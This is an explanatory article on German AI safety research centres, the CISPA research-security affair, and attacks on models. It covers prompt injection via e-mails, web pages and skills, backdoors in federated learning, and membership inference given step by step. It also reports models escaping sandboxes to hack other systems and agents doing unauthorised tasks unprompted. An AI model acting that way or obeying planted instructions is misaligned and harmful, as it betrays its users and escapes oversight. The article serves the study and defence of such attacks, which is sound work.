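# AI safety research in Germany: CISPA, the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, ELLIS Tübingen and TU Darmstadt

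## Who does this research, and what do they mean by safety?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems fail, how people can deliberately make them fail, and how to prevent both. Four places in Germany do a good deal of the technical work: the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken; the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern; the Tübingen groups of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems; and the Technical University (TU) of Darmstadt together with hessian.AI, the AI centre of the state of Hesse. Most of their funding is public. They do not all mean the same thing by "safety", partly because their researchers come from different fields. CISPA's are mostly security researchers, who start by considering what an attacker might do, while Tübingen's are mostly machine learning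 researchers, who start with a model and ask what it has learned.

Much of the work now concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. By predicting one piece after another, a language model can answer a question or write a computer program. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, an e-mail account or a command line. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may send a mistaken e-mail before anyone can stop it.

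### Security, robustness and alignment

Suppose an agent forwards a confidential message to the wrong person. If it was following an instruction that a stranger had planted in an earlier e-mail, that is a failure of security, the protection of a system against someone who deliberately tries to make it fail or leak. If a typing error in the request caused the mistake, the model lacked robustness, which is how far its output stays correct when its input changes, by accident or through an attacker. If the request was clear and the model interpreted the request correctly, but forwarded the message because that was the quickest way to finish the task, that is a failure of alignment, which is whether an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, with or without an attacker. The mail server's log might look the same in all three cases, but a filter against planted instructions would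 not prevent the last.

The institutions prefer a wider term, "trustworthy AI", which covers AI that is secure, private, robust, fair and explainable. CISPA lists it as one of its fields, alongside cybersecurity and privacy, and Mario Fritz, who leads a machine learning group there, talks about making intelligent systems comply with "our expectations on security, privacy, and safety". The term is convenient for a funding programme but less useful for working out what a particular study tested, since it can apply to both a paper on hospital records and a paper on an agent that deceives its user.

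Security and alignment researchers can see the same event very differently, as became clear in October 2026, when 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026). The signatories included Rebekka Burkholz and Thorsten Eisenhofer of CISPA. Several organisations had disclosed that their AI models had escaped from poorly secured sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside them, and had broken into other organisations' systems. An alignment researcher wants to know why the model did something nobody had asked for, while a security engineer wants to know why the test machine had a route to the internet, and may well call the incident ordinary negligence.

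The signatories want both more alignment research and better containment. The surest form of containment is airgapping, which means cutting the machine off from the internet. A model without a connection cannot attack anyone over the network, whatever its goals, but it also cannot do most of what people want an agent for. Once the operator opens a connection, somebody has to decide which actions to permit. A sensible decision depends on how well anyone can predict the model's behaviour, so security engineers have to consider alignment too.

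The signatories therefore recommend that organisations building or testing models capable of hacking airgap them by default for now. They also want an international body to set standards for alignment and for containment that allows some access to the outside, and to keep a record of failures. Organisations would have to report such failures to this body, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter states a position and presents no experiments. The signatories do not say how predictable a model must be before it may have an outside connection, and they admit that finding the balance is "a significant challenge".

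### The centres and their people

CISPA is a non-profit company owned by the federal government and Saarland. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella organisation of Germany's large state research centres. *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the Greens, puts the owners' shares of the funding at 90 and 10 per cent, the usual Helmholtz split. In 2025, however, Saarland's share of the two owners' funding was closer to a fifth. Federal ministries paid about €53.2 million, including project grants, and Saarland paid about €12.5 million, according to CISPA's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The European Union gave about €4.2 million. OpenAI made an unrestricted gift of between €20,000 and €30,000, well under a thousandth of the year's income,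 and Apple gave more than ten times as much for a cooperation.

CISPA has more than 40 research groups, on topics from cryptography to the behaviour of computer users, and AI is only part of their work. Fritz studies attacks on machine learning systems and the privacy of those systems. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic study what models retain of their training data and how to limit it. Yang Zhang measures how models leak data and how users bypass their safeguards with prompts. Lea Schönherr studies attacks on speech and language models, and Eisenhofer studies the security of machine learning more generally. Burkholz has a background in theory and studies how neural networks learn and how small they can be made.

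In June 2025 an international panel gave CISPA the top grade in every category. Theobald (2025) reported for CISPA's press office, in *CISPA Rated „Outstanding!“ in All Categories by International Review Panel*, that the panel separately gave the same grade to a new flagship initiative on trustworthy AI, for which the federal government had provided dedicated money. The reviewers looked at scientific quality, support for young researchers, diversity, technology transfer, and national and international collaboration. Theobald does not list how well the centre protected its results among the criteria. A year later, CISPA was criticised for its collaboration abroad, which the panel had counted in its favour.

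MPI-SWS is much smaller than CISPA, and its Saarbrücken building is a short walk away. It belongs to the Max Planck Society, which the federal government and the states fund in roughly equal parts. The society gives its directors great freedom to choose what they study. The institute's AI work focuses more on people than on attackers. Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez, in Kaiserslautern, studies how people decide when a machine advises them, and how to design the advice so that they decide better. Krishna Gummadi works on fairness and on what language models memorise, and Adish Singla works on AI that teaches.

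ELLIS is the name of both a network and an institute. The network consists of units, and Engel (2025) explains in *15 research institutions and universities join "ELSA"* that a unit may be a group of universities and institutes or a single legal entity. Researchers in a unit typically keep their existing jobs, so a Darmstadt professor in the Darmstadt unit still works for TU Darmstadt. Tübingen has a unit, which links the university with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and it also has the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an employer with its own budget and group leaders. The institute started in 2023 with a pledge of €100 million over ten years from the Hector Foundation, a private charity, whereas its neighbours are largely state-funded.

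Alignment research is also best established at the institute. Maksym Andriushchenko leads a group on AI safety and alignment, and his work includes testing whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Jonas Geiping studies how models can be both safe and efficient, and how their safeguards fail. Sahar Abdelnabi works on the security of agents and on how models behave when they can detect that they are being tested. She earned her doctorate under Fritz at CISPA, where she did some of her best-known work. Tübingen also has a UK grant for its research.

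TU Darmstadt has research traditions in both security and machine learning. In 2020 the state of Hesse set up hessian.AI, a joint centre of thirteen universities in the state, hosted by Darmstadt, and promised about €38 million for the first years and some twenty new professorships. Iryna Gurevych works on language processing and on how reliable language models' output is. Kristian Kersting combines machine learning with logical reasoning and has built filters that recognise unsafe images. Marcus Rohrbach studies models that handle both images and text, including when they should decline to answer.

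Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, who runs the system security laboratory in Darmstadt, has studied backdoors in federated learning for years. In federated learning, several parties, such as hospitals or millions of telephones, each train a copy of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which averages them into a common model. The method is attractive because nobody has to share their data, but this also means that the server cannot inspect what a participant trained on. A dishonest participant can send changes that install a backdoor, so that the common model works normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers have to build effective backdoors to show that a defence against them works. In 2022, Sadeghi's group published a defence called FLAME, in which the server first discards changes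 that point in an unusual direction, then shrinks any that are suspiciously large, and finally adds a little random noise to counteract what remains of the backdoor.

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, linked several of these places for four years. The network began on 1 September 2022 with 26 founding members in eight countries and with Fritz as coordinator. It builds on ELLIS but focuses on security and safety. Engel (2025) reports in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* that the EU grant paid for common benchmarks, travel for researchers, and €60,000 each for twelve small companies. ELSA's experts also advised the EU's AI Office on how to apply the AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence. In September 2025 fifteen more members joined, including the universities of Freiburg and Jena. More than 220 papers acknowledge ELSA,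 but this count doesn't show which of them would have appeared without it.

The European Commission extended ELSA's EU grant, which was due to end in August 2025, to 31 August 2026. The similarly named ELSIS project has German federal funding. In its register entry for 2025, CISPA lists ELSA among its European projects but does not list ELSIS among its federal ones.

### The CISPA affair

On 18 June 2026 the business daily Handelsblatt reported on CISPA's dealings with institutions in China through cooperation projects, joint papers and guest stays, some of which may be relevant to security. Deutschlandfunk's *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026) summarised the central allegation that researchers at the centre had links to Chinese universities close to the military. The federal research ministry promised a quick clarification, according to *Forschungsministerium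 verlangt Aufklärung von Cispa* (2026).

The ministry's own answers in parliament suggest, as Asar and colleagues noted, that the security agencies told it in 2023 of continuing concerns about CISPA. The ministry reportedly then demanded a research security strategy. CISPA first presented one to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026, eight days before the article appeared. On 2 June, the ministry had publicly raised the prospect of permanently increasing the federal contribution by about €45 million a year, which would have nearly doubled it.

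On 22 June the two owners commissioned an external review, and CISPA's cooperation with China paused. The owners also released Michael Backes, the founding director, from his operational duties until the review ended. CISPA's *Shareholders decide on independent review of the allegations raised in the press* (2026) said this was to rule out any appearance of a conflict of interest, and that Backes kept his appointment and supported the step. A forensic team from the audit firm KPMG took on the review, which cost the federal government about €1.7 million, as *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026) later reported.

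Asar and colleagues asked whether anyone had checked papers written with Chinese institutions against export control and sanctions law before publication. The papers covered the manipulation of AI models, backdoors, and weaknesses in firmware, the software built into devices. Marc Henrichmann, the Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee overseeing the intelligence services, named attacks on AI systems and research on disinformation as the topics at issue, according to osna.fm's *German Politicians Worry Over CISPA's China Ties*. These topics largely overlap with CISPA's ordinary AI security work and with Sadeghi's in Darmstadt.

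Most of this research is also published, so anyone can read it. If anything leaked to China improperly, it would have to be something the papers leave out: working attack code, a weakness not yet reported to the manufacturer, an industrial partner's confidential data, or know-how that passes between people who share a laboratory. Some of the parliamentary questions concerned how many of the staff came from China, but a researcher's origin is not evidence of a leak. An audit can examine who had access to which files, what obligations came with a grant or a guest contract, and whether anyone checked.

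While the audit was under way, the government declined to give details of the case in its answer to a parliamentary question (21/7930), so as not to pre-empt the auditors. The Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026) reported this on 17 September. In August, the AfD had submitted its own question, *Forschungssicherheit in der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), which extended the matter to all Helmholtz centres.

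Research minister Dorothee Bär presented the first results of the special audit of CISPA on 23 September. According to the Bundestag's *Bär stellt erste Ergebnisse der CISPA-Sonderprüfung vor* (2026), security-relevant findings could have left CISPA at any time, but the auditors could neither confirm nor rule out that any had. They found failings in research security and in management. The harshest passage to become public calls the centre's organisation and technical measures "in no way" adequate to protect trade secrets from unauthorised disclosure abroad. *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) quotes it from the science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda.

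This finding concerns poor access controls and does not establish whether anyone exploited them. The poor controls may partly explain why that question remains open, since a centre that does not track access well will struggle to prove that nothing went missing. Outsiders cannot judge how solid the finding is because the report remains confidential, as the Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* (2026) noted. The Bundestag's research committee discussed the affair in October, but no details became public and the opposition complained of secrecy, according to Ronzheimer (2026) in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker*. The ministry that presented the results also has representatives on CISPA's supervisory board, and Asar and colleagues had asked whether KPMG's mandate extended to the ministry's own failures of oversight.

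Backes left CISPA altogether, as the Rhein-Zeitung's *Gründungsdirektor Backes verlässt das Cispa* (2026) reported on 24 September, the day after Bär's presentation. He had run the centre with a second managing director, Kevin Streit, and the July entry of the lobby register lists them both.

The centre's owners, the federal government and Saarland, are now reorganising it and taking power from its management, which in practice gives that power to politicians. Documents described in issue 35 of the Wiarda-Newsletter (2026) show that they were already extending their powers weeks before the audit ended. Two members of the supervisory board resigned in protest. One of them, the former Bosch manager Siegfried Dais, said the owners' treatment of Backes was probably incompatible with the rule of law. The ministry has since defended the curbs on the board as good governance, but Wiarda finds contradictions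 in that explanation.

Bär told Handelsblatt that German science needs to handle research security far more professionally, above all where a technology has both civilian and military uses. On that view, the audit result is bad enough even without a proven leak, because a centre for information security could not say what had happened to its own information. Alicia Hennig, a China specialist whom Henschel and colleagues also quote, sees a certain inertia about such risks in academia, where the ideal of open science still prevails.

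Backes replied on LinkedIn that exchanging information within deliberately chosen scientific partnerships is the foremost aim of science, not a fault or a breach. This is a serious defence of joint papers on attacks, because defenders of AI systems learn about weaknesses mainly from published work, and withholding such papers would also keep them from the people who have to repair the systems. But it does not address the auditors' complaint about trade secrets, which concerns information that the centre had not chosen to share with anyone.

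The dispute is now about rules that would apply to everybody. The Christian Democrats' parliamentary group has drafted a ten-point plan on research security, still unpublished in early October 2026. Wiarda called it an attack on the institutional autonomy of research organisations and read it as contradicting the advice that the German Science and Humanities Council, the government's main advisory body on science, gave in May 2025. The Social Democrats, who govern in coalition with the Christian Democrats, responded with their own paper. According to issue 37 of the Wiarda-Newsletter (2026), they also want more binding requirements and a larger role for the security agencies, but they would decide case by case according to risk and would not give the state direct control over what institutes do. The outcome matters a great deal to a group that builds attacks on language models in order to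 publish them, and the two parties had not yet agreed in mid-October.

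## How are models and agents attacked, and how is a defence tested?

Researchers worked out how to test defences on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "lorry", long before there were AI agents to protect. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer. Many researchers proposed defences, and others broke most of them. The defences had usually passed their developers' own tests, which were therefore inadequate.

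The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly under every change of size at most ε. In the most common version, ε limits how far an attacker may move each pixel. A typical value is 8/255, or eight steps up or down on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For a classifier f and n pictures xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of pictures for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

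Here δ is the change and ‖δ‖ is its size. Leaving the picture alone counts as a change of size zero, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so testers attack the classifier and count the pictures it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that a picture is not robust, but an attack may fail simply because it was weak. The measured figure is therefore an upper limit, and a careless tester will overstate robustness.

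The usual attack, projected gradient descent, works in small steps. At each step the attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error responds to a change in each pixel. The attacker then moves the pixels in the direction that increases the error and pulls back any that have moved more than ε. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced inflated results partly to two details of this procedure. Attackers kept the step size fixed, so the search often stalled, and they used a measure of error whose gradient almost vanishes when the classifier is very confident. If a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by a thousand, its decisions stay the same, but the computer may round the gradient to zero and leave the attack with no direction to follow. When Croce and Hein, both in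 Tübingen, divided a published model's scores by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves the tester no settings to choose. Two are improved gradient attacks that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and each uses a different measure of error. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth tries changes and checks the output without using gradients, so it can work where gradients are useless. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

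Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and the four attacks together flip 350 of those 900. Its ordinary accuracy is 90 per cent, but its robust accuracy is 55 per cent, because only 550 pictures survive all four attacks. A new attack can only lower robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. A fifth attack that flipped another 30 pictures, for example, would reduce it to 52 per cent.

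Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. Some of the overestimates came from researchers who had tried to follow published testing guidelines.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public ranking of models' robustness, based on AutoAttack. Andriushchenko was then at EPFL in Lausanne. The organisers test every model themselves. They exclude models that have zero gradients, make random choices or run a separate optimisation for each answer, because these features often hinder the attack without making the model more robust. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are tailored to one particular defence, and list the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has obtained for each model.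 In 2021 the leading model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, classified 92 per cent of the pictures correctly without an attack and 67 per cent under attack.

RobustBench is still the most widely used ranking of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the robust models in that ranking with ordinary ones. The robust models are less accurate on unaltered pictures. The gap is smaller for the newest ones but still substantial, especially with a hundred classes instead of ten.

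Language models have no comparable ε. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while adding a page of padding may not affect it, so nobody can list every change a model should withstand. Testers therefore depend even more on how inventive their attackers are.

### Instructions in other people's text

Some users write jailbreak prompts to try to get round a model's safety rules. Shen, Backes, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at CISPA collected more than a thousand of these prompts from online communities and found that a few worked almost every time on leading models of the day. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an e-mail. The attacker does not need access to the model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The team, which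 included Abdelnabi and Fritz, came from Saarland University, the company sequire technology and CISPA.

Suppose Anna asks her e-mail assistant to summarise the day's messages. One is from a supplier, who gives a delivery date and asks any software summarising the message to do so in rhyme. The application joins the developer's instructions, Anna's request and the messages into a single text, which the model receives as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model may well follow the supplier's request and give the delivery date in rhyme, even though nobody has broken into Anna's account and the mail server has worked properly. This is harmless, but if the assistant can also send e-mail, a malicious supplier could ask for something worse.

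The model cannot reliably tell Anna's words from the supplier's, because both reach it in the same form. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes the input as "one undifferentiated token stream". A developer can put markers around the e-mails and instruct the model to obey nothing between them, but the markers are also text, and how reliably the model follows them depends on its training. Some operating systems can enforce this kind of rule by letting a program write to an area of memory or execute what is in it, but never both. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. The developer also cannot simply remove every instruction from the e-mails, because Anna will want to know that a colleague has asked her to reply by Friday.

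Greshake and colleagues tested their attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. It could read the page open in the user's browser, including text that the user could not see. Such hidden text made the assistant ask for the user's name, recommend fraudulent links and summarise sources wrongly. The researchers often had to state only a goal, and the model generated the persuasive text itself. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a page, and in most cases the effect of prompts from a page lasted for the whole conversation.

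Other results were weaker or more artificial. The researchers could influence the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, through comments in somebody else's code, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs. They also built a mock e-mail assistant, with no connection to real accounts, thatSent a planted message on to the people in its address book, as a computer worm would. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but the researchers did not measure how often they worked.

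### A detector and 839 attackers

After moving to Microsoft, Abdelnabi worked with colleagues there and Fritz at CISPA to look for signs of such an attack inside the model (*Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024). A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The team recorded the activations after the model had read only the user's request, and again after it had also read the outside text. They subtracted the first set of activations from the second and trained a simple classifier on the differences. In Anna's case, an ordinary delivery notice should leave the model's task unchanged, while the request for rhyme should shift the activations in a way the classifier recognises.

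The detector, TaskTracker, had a ROC AUC of at least 0.99 on all six models tested. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one; random guessing would give 0.5. Though trained only on harmless planted tasks, it also recognised malicious ones. It could also distinguish a question addressed to the model from the same question occurring naturally in a paragraph, although only the model's later layers carried that information.

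On a harder collection, with very long documents, several languages and unusual encodings, TaskTracker's AUC fell to 0.934. A commercial classifier trained on similar material scored 0.959. After retraining on such material, TaskTracker reached 0.989. The method requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models usually lack. It also flags an injected instruction whether or not the model would have obeyed it. Above all, the attackers in these tests had not tried to evade TaskTracker.

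*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public contest in which people e-mailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user had not requested. Over two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, and the best teams won prizes. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned after each attempt which steps of the attack had succeeded, but they could not see the assistant's reply or the developer's instructions.

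The organisers used three detectors, which were a commercial text classifier, TaskTracker and an LLM judge (a second language model that looks for attacks). They also tried spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data. The table gives results from the first phase. The share of teams is for the scenario in which participants had to extract a figure from another e-mail, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The number of attempts is an average over all scenarios for teams that eventually succeeded. For the last column, the organisers later reran the detectors on every e-mail that had made the assistant send something, using thresholds that produced no false alarms on harmless test e-mails.

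| Defence | Teams that got past it | Attempts before first success | Attack e-mails detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99% |
| All together | 17% | – | – |

TaskTracker's detection rate of 76 per cent is much less reassuring than its earlier AUC, although the two are not directly comparable because this test used a strict threshold. The detector caught 95 per cent of the same e-mails when a newer model supplied the activations. The LLM judge performed best, but it needs more compute because a second model has to process every message.

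Fewer than one per cent of first-phase submissions succeeded completely. E-mails that escaped detection were less likely to work: only 4 per cent of them got the assistant to send something, compared with about 19 per cent of those that a detector flagged. For the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers had changed several things at once, it is unclear which change was decisive.

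They released the attacks so that others could test against them. The debate about CISPA is also relevant to this practice. They then replayed the attacks, without the detectors, on models that had not been in the contest. Against GPT-5 mini, 47 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and against GPT-5, 23 per cent did. GPT-5 had failed in at most 0.2 per cent of cases on older collections of attacks. Meta SecAlign, a model specially trained to ignore instructions in data, failed in under 5 per cent of cases on the older collections and 32 per cent on the new one. Developers had evidently become good at resisting the older collections, which consist mostly of variations on a few templates.

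The organisers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the successful ones. Ten (2 per cent) worked on GPT-5.2 and 90 (18 per cent) on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. The attacking model could not learn from its failures, so a persistent attacker could probably succeed more often.

### Agents with more to do

In 2025, Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, including Andriushchenko, published *OS-Harm*, a benchmark of 150 tasks for agents that operate a whole desktop computer, including its browser, mail program and code editor. It covers three kinds of harm: deliberately harmful requests from the user, prompt injections by a third party, and mistakes or misbehaviour by the agent with no attacker involved. Agents based on o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro directly carried out many of the harmful requests, were fairly vulnerable to simple injections, and occasionally did something unsafe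 unprompted.

Since then, agents have acquired skills, which are folders of instructions and programs, usually written by other people, that a user installs to teach an agent a new task. Marking outside text as data doesn't protect against harmful skills, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. In *Skill-Inject*, a study mainly from Tübingen, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) planted harmful instructions in otherwise useful skills and combined them with ordinary tasks to make 202 test cases.

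Some of the planted instructions were plainly destructive, and no agent should have followed them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 8.5 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 16 per cent, GPT-5.2 in 18 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 43 per cent and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68 per cent. Moving an instruction to a different line of the file could strongly affect whether an agent followed it. An attacker who could try five positions succeeded at least once against Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 67 per cent of the instructions, compared with 46 per cent in single runs.

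Other instructions were harmful only in context. Copying a file to a backup server, for example, is sensible if the company runs the server but leaks data if a stranger does. The researchers therefore gave agents a written policy that either allowed or forbade the action. Across three models, the agents carried out the instruction in 47 per cent of cases without a policy, 43 per cent when the policy expressly allowed it and 26 per cent when the policy forbade it. The policy made the agents more cautious, but they were poor at applying what it said. LLM judges that screened the skills recognised most of the planted instructions, but most of the judges also rejected ones that the policy allowed.

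Abdelnabi, now in Tübingen, and Eugene Bagdasarian of the University of Massachusetts Amherst take a more radical position in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026). They argue that separating data from instructions is the wrong aim for capable agents. If an e-mail asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it, the right response depends on whether she has, and sorting the e-mail's sentences into instructions and data can't establish that.

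Their proof considers two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker has invented it. The agent therefore pays with the same probability p in both. It falls for the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. These two error rates always add up to one, so a developer can reduce one only by increasing the other. The proof is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it does not show how often such pairs occur. If the agent can ask the head of department or check a digital signature, the situations no longer look the same.

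The experiments suggest that current agents have trouble well before they reach this limit. In one, the user asked only for a summary, and an attacking model tried to get the assistant to send an e-mail. The attacker had three series of up to 15 attempts for each of 150 scenarios, and could revise its e-mail after every failure. It succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7 per cent of scenarios, although the original e-mails had worked in fewer than one per cent. The most effective e-mails also worked unchanged in 63 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 93 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. Developers have since released newer models, but a low failure rate on fixed attacks would be weak evidence that those are safe.

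Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also found that training a model to resist prompt injection can backfire. When the user had not authorised a reply, an ordinary Llama model still replied to about half of the e-mails, and the SecAlign version of Llama replied to more than 85 per cent. Neither model sent anything when they tested it on 4,300 attacks from the LLMail-Inject contest, although the contest's organisers had measured a 32 per cent success rate against SecAlign. The instructions may explain part of the difference, since Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had told the assistant to report suspicious content. An attack success rate applies to a model together with its instructions and tools, and can change a lot when a developer changes them.

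Some failures occurred without an attacker. The researchers gave agents an e-mail thread containing one task that the user had authorised and one, sending a message to an outsider, that the user had not. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised task in 34 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 per cent. Neither did so once the user had stated that messages to outsiders needed approval. Writing down such limits is probably the easiest precaution available to a company that uses these agents.

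A stricter approach limits what the agent can do, whatever it reads. In a design called CaMeL, one model plans the actions from the user's request and never sees outside text, while another processes the outside text and cannot choose actions. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested this design on an agent that held a secret and was based on a small Llama model. Attackers never obtained the secret with CaMeL, but they did in 21 per cent of cases with no defence, 33 per cent with SecAlign and 39 per cent when the developers labelled outside text as such.

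Under this design, the supplier's sentence could still make Anna's summary rhyme, because it can influence the text that the second model produces, but it could not make the assistant send anything. The design also prevents a genuine approval that arrives by e-mail from triggering a refund, and it prevents an installed skill from changing the plan, even though people install skills for that purpose. Isolation therefore suits tasks that the user can specify fully in advance. For other tasks, somebody has to check the claim or ask Anna.

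## What do models keep from their training data, and can it be removed or blocked?

Some failures come from a model's training data, unlike prompt injections, which reach the model through text it processes while working. Developers collect billions of texts and pictures from the web, too many for anyone to check. Some are private or under copyright, and some of the pictures are violent or pornographic. A model may later reproduce such an item, reveal that it was in the training data, or generate new pictures like it.

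### Whose records did the model train on?

Membership inference means finding out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It works because many models are more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones. If a hospital trains a classifier on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can establish that Anna's record was among them learns that she has the disease, even without seeing the record.

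Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker needs only the model's answers. Their attack was laborious, with several imitations of the target model and a separate attack classifier for every class. At CISPA, Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *ML-Leaks*, a team that included Fritz and Backes, got by with one of each:

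1. The attacker collects data similar to the hospital's, splits it in half, and trains an imitation, or "shadow model", on one half only.
2. The attacker runs both halves through the shadow model and notes the three highest class probabilities for each record. The attack classifier learns to tell from these three numbers whether a record was in the training half.
3. The attacker submits Anna's record to the hospital's model and gives the three highest probabilities to the attack classifier, which answers "member" or "non-member".

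Salem and colleagues tested this on a classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in a hundred classes. The attack found 95 per cent of the training pictures, and 95 per cent of the pictures it labelled as training pictures were labelled correctly. The older method, with ten shadow models, did no better. The attacker did not need similar data, since a shadow model trained on newsgroup posts worked almost as well against the picture classifier. The simplest version uses no shadow model, and the attacker only checks whether the highest probability exceeds a threshold.

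These figures partly reflect test conditions that favoured the attack. The CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy was only 22 per cent on new pictures, 78 percentage points lower than on its training set, so it had largely memorised its examples. On a set of personal records where that gap was two points, the attack did about as well as guessing. In addition, half of the records used to test the attack came from the training set. If only one in a hundred had, an attack with the same error rates would have been right about only 16 per cent of the records it flagged as training data.

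Salem and colleagues also tried dropout, a standard technique that disables random connections during training, which makes memorisation harder. It reduced both 95 per cent figures to about 60 and lowered the classifier's accuracy by one point. But dropout does not guarantee protection against new attacks, which had already defeated many defences of image classifiers.

Differential privacy does offer one. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training procedure produces. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, D and D′ two datasets that differ only in Anna's record, and R any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if, whichever of the two datasets comes first,

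Pr[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ R] + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the limit on pixel changes, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A smaller ε means stricter privacy. In practice, developers limit how far any single example can move the model at each training step, then add random noise.

To see how much protection a given ε provides, suppose that δ = 0 and that an attacker initially thinks it equally likely that Anna's record was or was not in the data. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after examining the model are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities, which the inequality caps at e^ε. The attacker's certainty can therefore be at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 this is 73 per cent. For ε = 8, a common setting in research on language models, it is 99.97 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. Real attacks may achieve much less than the bound allows,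 but the evidence for that would again have to come from experiments.

### Private data and rented models

A hospital that wants a language model for its own records will probably adapt an existing one, either a closed model, such as GPT-4, on the provider's servers or an open model that it downloads. Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues at CISPA, including Boenisch and Dziedzic, compared four differentially private methods for adapting closed models with three for open ones in *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (2024).

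Customers cannot retrain a closed model directly, so the methods for closed models work through the prompt. In one method, the hospital divides its records among a hundred prompts, runs each prompt through the model, and takes a vote on the answers with random noise added. This protects patients against people who query the finished system, but the provider still receives the prompts with the records in them. Three of the four methods exposed much of the training data to the provider, and all four exposed every later query. The fourth kept the records inside the hospital by preparing the prompt on an open model, but a hospital that can run such a model could adapt that model instead of using the provider's.

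The open models also did well on accuracy and price. With ε = 8, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) correctly classified 96.0 per cent of sentences as positive or negative, compared with 95.9 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. Ten thousand queries to GPT-4 Turbo cost $138, while adapting Llama 3 and running the same number of queries cost about $28. BART-Large, a much smaller open model, scored better than GPT-3 Davinci at summarising chat conversations and cost less than $5, compared with $666 for Davinci.

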